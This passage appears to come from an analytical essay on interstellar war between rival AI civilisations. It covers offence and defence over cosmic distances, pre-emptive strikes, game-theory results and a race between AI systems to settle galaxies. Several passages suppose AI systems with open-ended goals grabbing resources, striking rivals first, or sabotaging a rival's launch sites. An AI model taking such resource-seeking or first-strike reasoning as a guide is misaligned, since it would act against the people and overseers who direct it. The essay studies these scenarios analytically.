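The timing would also make surprise difficult. Projectiles at 90% of the speed of light would have to leave about 280,000 years before laser beams to arrive at the same time. A defender that noticed the launches would have that long to prepare for both. It could also keep hidden weapons for a *second strike*, retaliation after a surprise attack. The swarms that power the attacker's largest lasers orbit stars, where they are easy to hit, so an attacker that scattered its civilisation for safety would have to give up some of its best weapons.

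### When the attacker could still win

A civilisation that kept most of its industry around stars could lose nearly all of it in the first attack. Humanity is in a worse position, since almost everything we have is on one planet with a predictable orbit. The defender's advantage therefore belongs to civilisations that have prepared by spreading out. Signals take far longer to travel between scattered computers than between crowded ones, so an AI civilisation would have to think more slowly as a whole to be safe. A rival could slow it down without attacking, because the threat of attack could be enough to make it scatter its computers.

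Millidge expects a paperclip maximiser to stay at home, because it would get more paperclips by converting its own galaxy than by using that matter to fight a war. But a system whose goal was to destroy or punish another civilisation might attack even at a net loss of resources, and could continue a bombardment for as long as it was willing to commit resources to it. The defender might survive indefinitely without being able to end the bombardment.

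The critic calls Millidge's result circular because Millidge assumes that the two sides are equal, but a defender could hold out even against a much stronger attacker. If stopping an attack took a thousandth of the resources needed to make it, a civilisation with a hundred galaxies couldn't overwhelm a prepared defender with one. The actual ratio is unknown and would depend on how well the attacker could hide its projectiles.

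Defence is harder over short distances. Between neighbouring stars, an attacker's information is only years old, and a laser with an aperture of about 150 km could focus on a 300 km target. Millidge thinks the defender would still have an advantage in such a war, but a small one, much less than in a war between galaxies. Rival AI systems in the same galaxy would therefore be a greater threat to each other than to rivals in another galaxy such as Andromeda.

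Within the solar system, peace might depend on fear of retaliation rather than good defences. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* reports the astrobiologist Charles Cockell's argument that space colonies might avoid war because one large hole in a dome could kill thousands of people. That danger would restrain AI systems much less, since they don't need air. Their data centres and radiators would be fragile too, but they could keep backups almost anywhere.

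### Whether settling space creates enemies

Good defences would reduce the gains from war, but they wouldn't remove its causes. In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, Torres (2018) argues that settling space could make human extinction more likely. Settlers on different worlds would evolve, redesign their bodies and minds, and develop their own languages, religions and governments. Eventually they might not understand each other's intentions. Torres draws on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that people with no common ruler live in constant fear of attack. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Torres concludes in a related paper that we should delay settlement for as long as possible.

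AI settlers could avoid some of this. Software can copy itself exactly and check the copies for errors, so a system could keep the same goals on a million worlds. But it would have to stop its copies from improving themselves independently, or reconcile the changes through messages that take years to arrive. Copies that never changed would keep the original goals, but they might fall behind rivals that kept improving.

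In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018), a reply to Torres, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that human aggression is a product of natural selection and that intelligent beings who have moved beyond biology would lose it. This is his weakest argument, because Omohundro and Bostrom give reasons for conflict that apply to almost any system with open-ended goals, however it came to exist. Ćirković himself predicts that an AI that wanted to build spaceships would outcompete one that wanted to make paperclips and would fill the universe with its own values. This would be a kind of natural selection that favours systems that expand.

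His arguments about distance are better. A defender would have an enormous advantage in information and supplies, and could destroy its planets and asteroids to stop an invader from using them. An attacker in search of resources could go elsewhere, because billions of stars in our galaxy would remain undefended even if settlers had taken 99% of them. This last reason would no longer apply once settlers had claimed everything, but by then most of them would have had time to build defences.

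Ćirković also rejects Torres's suggestion that future weapons might destroy whole galaxies. Scattering the Milky Way's stars would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, equivalent to converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. Even if this were possible, it would take tens of millions of years, and the enemy could survive among the scattered stars.

His most effective reply is that people and machines would also become more diverse if they all stayed on Earth, where enemies could reach each other much more easily. If diversity causes war, keeping everyone on one planet seems a poor way to prevent it. Torres may still be right that settlers would come to fear one another, but whether they would fight depends more on how far apart they are and how well they can defend themselves.

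### Striking first across interstellar distances

A civilisation that wants nothing from its neighbour could still attack it out of fear. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), civilisations hide because any that reveals itself risks destruction by another that can't be sure of its intentions. Korhonen finds that American strategists reasoned in much the same way in the early Cold War. They argued that if war has some chance of happening every year, it will happen eventually, and that it will be worse once the enemy has more weapons. In 1954, a study group for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested to President Eisenhower that the United States start a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten it.

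The United States didn't do this, partly because it couldn't be sure of destroying every Soviet bomb. Korhonen thinks an interstellar attacker would be even less sure of success, because its information would be years or centuries old and its target might have grown much stronger by the time the weapons arrived. A few survivors could rebuild and take revenge, and other civilisations might notice the attack and treat the attacker as a threat. He adds that a civilisation has little reason to destroy a neighbour that could never harm it, so the neighbours most likely to be attacked are also those most likely to be able to retaliate.

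Long distances could even make deterrence more stable than it is on Earth, where governments may have only minutes to decide. If weapons take decades to arrive, the victim can investigate before it retaliates. Korhonen's argument doesn't cover accidents or attacks driven by hatred, though he thinks retaliation could probably deter some irrational attackers.

*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) reports a less reassuring result from a computer simulation. The model has two civilisations whose technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. On each turn, the program picks one at random, and that civilisation can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack destroys a weaker target within range. A civilisation loses 1 point if it is destroyed. "Selfish" civilisations lose nothing by attacking, while "weakly universalist"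 ones, which would prefer not to destroy others, lose 0.1 points.

In the most important experiments, a weaker civilisation may be about to overtake a stronger one. Kuusela and Roy calculated the stronger one's best move under different beliefs:

| The stronger civilisation | What it believes about the weaker one | How often it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | It is selfish and plans ahead | Always |
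| Prefers not to destroy others | It acts at random | More often if it seems likely to overtake |
| Prefers not to destroy others | It has the same preference and plans ahead | Never |
| Prefers not to destroy others | It plans ahead, but has a 50% chance of being selfish | Up to about 23% of the time |

Two civilisations that would both rather live in peace can still end up at war if one is unsure about the other. Under this uncertainty, the weaker side chose to hide about 30% to 50% of the time, compared with almost never when each side knew that the other preferred peace.

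The 23% figure has a margin of error of almost 25 percentage points, so the size of the effect is unclear. But the effect is probably real, because the stronger civilisation attacked in 14% to 23% of runs in each of the four groups where it was most confident of being overtaken, and it never attacked when it knew its neighbour's preferences.

The model leaves out most of what Korhonen and Millidge rely on. In it, attacks and observations are instantaneous, a successful attack leaves no survivors, and the civilisations know each other's location but can't communicate. It fits two AI systems in the same solar system better than two in different galaxies. Even within one solar system, AI systems that could talk or inspect each other's code might remove the uncertainty that causes the attack.

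It also has only two players. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, found that ten of sixteen earlier treatments of the problem assume that everyone knows who else is present. Dam asks how likely it can be that an unseen third party will intervene before striking first stops being a safe recommendation. Suppose striking gives an agent *m* more periods of survival on average if nobody else acts. Let *a* be its chance of surviving a period in which nobody attacks it, and *n* the number of periods after the first. Striking is then certain to remain the better choice only if the chance of outside intervention is at most

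*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)).

In Dam's example, the neighbour is certain to attack, *a* is 0.9 and *n* is 2. Striking first gives 2.63 periods of survival on average and doing nothing gives 1.91, so *m* is about 0.72 and the threshold is about 45%. If the agent plans 200 periods ahead, the threshold falls to about 4%, so even a small chance of being watched matters more to an agent that plans further ahead.

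This result undermines the claim that striking first is always rational, but it doesn't establish that any other policy is. Dam shows only that, above the threshold, some belief about the third party would make another choice better, not that striking is a mistake. A hidden observer might punish an attacker, but it might also attack a civilisation that had stayed peaceful. Dam applies the same reasoning to cooperation and to doing nothing.

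Language models have also played alien civilisations, in *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (2024). The paper gave the militaristic civilisations a doctrine of pre-emptive attack, and they attacked weaker neighbours. It presents this as support for Stephen Hawking's warning against revealing ourselves to aliens, but because the doctrine was built in, the result is very weak evidence of what real civilisations would do.

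### AI systems of alien origin

An AI civilisation from Earth might also meet one built by aliens, which would probably be much older. Korhonen cites an estimate that the median rocky planet in our galaxy is 1.8 billion years older than the Earth. A system with a billion years' head start could have settled the whole galaxy many times over.

Earth's survival makes an old, hostile system nearby seem unlikely. Life has been changing the Earth's atmosphere for hundreds of millions of years, and a civilisation with very large telescopes could have noticed. Korhonen adds that an ancient hostile civilisation would have had time to place automated weapons near most stars, and that waiting for a victim to develop technology would be a poor strategy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here if such an attack had succeeded. A system that cared only about rivals might also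 ignore bacteria and forests and act only when it detected another AI.

An alien system in a distant galaxy would face the same difficulties as Millidge's attacker in Andromeda. The greatest danger would come from meeting such a system too early, because a young AI civilisation with its first Dyson swarm would be easy to see and unable to hide or retaliate.

An alien system might not need weapons. Ćirković suggests that anyone who wanted to spread an ideology across space would need fewer resources to send radio signals or self-copying software than to send an army. A message could contain the design of an AI, with a promise of useful knowledge for whoever built it. The receiver could defend itself simply by not running the program. But if several rivals on Earth received the message, each might fear that another would run it first.

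### If the first settlers keep what they take

If defence has the advantage over attack, territory is very hard to take from anyone who has held it long enough to prepare. Millidge expects most galaxies to end up with a single owner, after a short war if rival settlers arrive at about the same time. Rob Wiblin, who presented the argument in a 2026 video for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes the result as a stable patchwork that forms during a land grab of a few million years.

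That would protect cruel civilisations from conquest as well as peaceful ones. If an AI system with terrible goals settled a galaxy first, nobody outside could easily remove it or help its victims. Outsiders could offer it a trade, but exchanging an offer and a reply would take millions of years.

The system that arrived first would have the advantage, even if it had left later. Suppose one system sends out ships at 90% of the speed of light, and a rival follows a century later at 99%. The rival would overtake after 990 light years and reach most of the Milky Way first, since the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. If both travelled at the same speed, the first to leave would arrive a century ahead everywhere. A century would be long enough to complete a Dyson swarm on Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, but five years would not. The fiercest fighting might therefore happen around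 stars that both sides reached within a few years of each other, before either had built its defences.

A rush to settle would also make war in the solar system more likely. A system that saw its rival preparing to launch might expect to lose most of the galaxy permanently. Before the ships left, it could still stop the rival by destroying a few launch sites. The prospect of peace between galaxies in the distant future could therefore give rival systems a reason to fight before settlement begins.

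Two rival AI systems would have good reason to divide the stars by agreement rather than fight over them. There are far more stars than either could use for a very long time, and they are easy to divide. If both systems delayed their launches by a year to negotiate, they would lose almost nothing on journeys of thousands or millions of years, but a system that waited alone could lose a great deal. The agreement would be hardest to keep at the beginning, when either side could secretly send ships into the other's share. Once both had settled and fortified their own territory, neither would gain by breaking the agreement.
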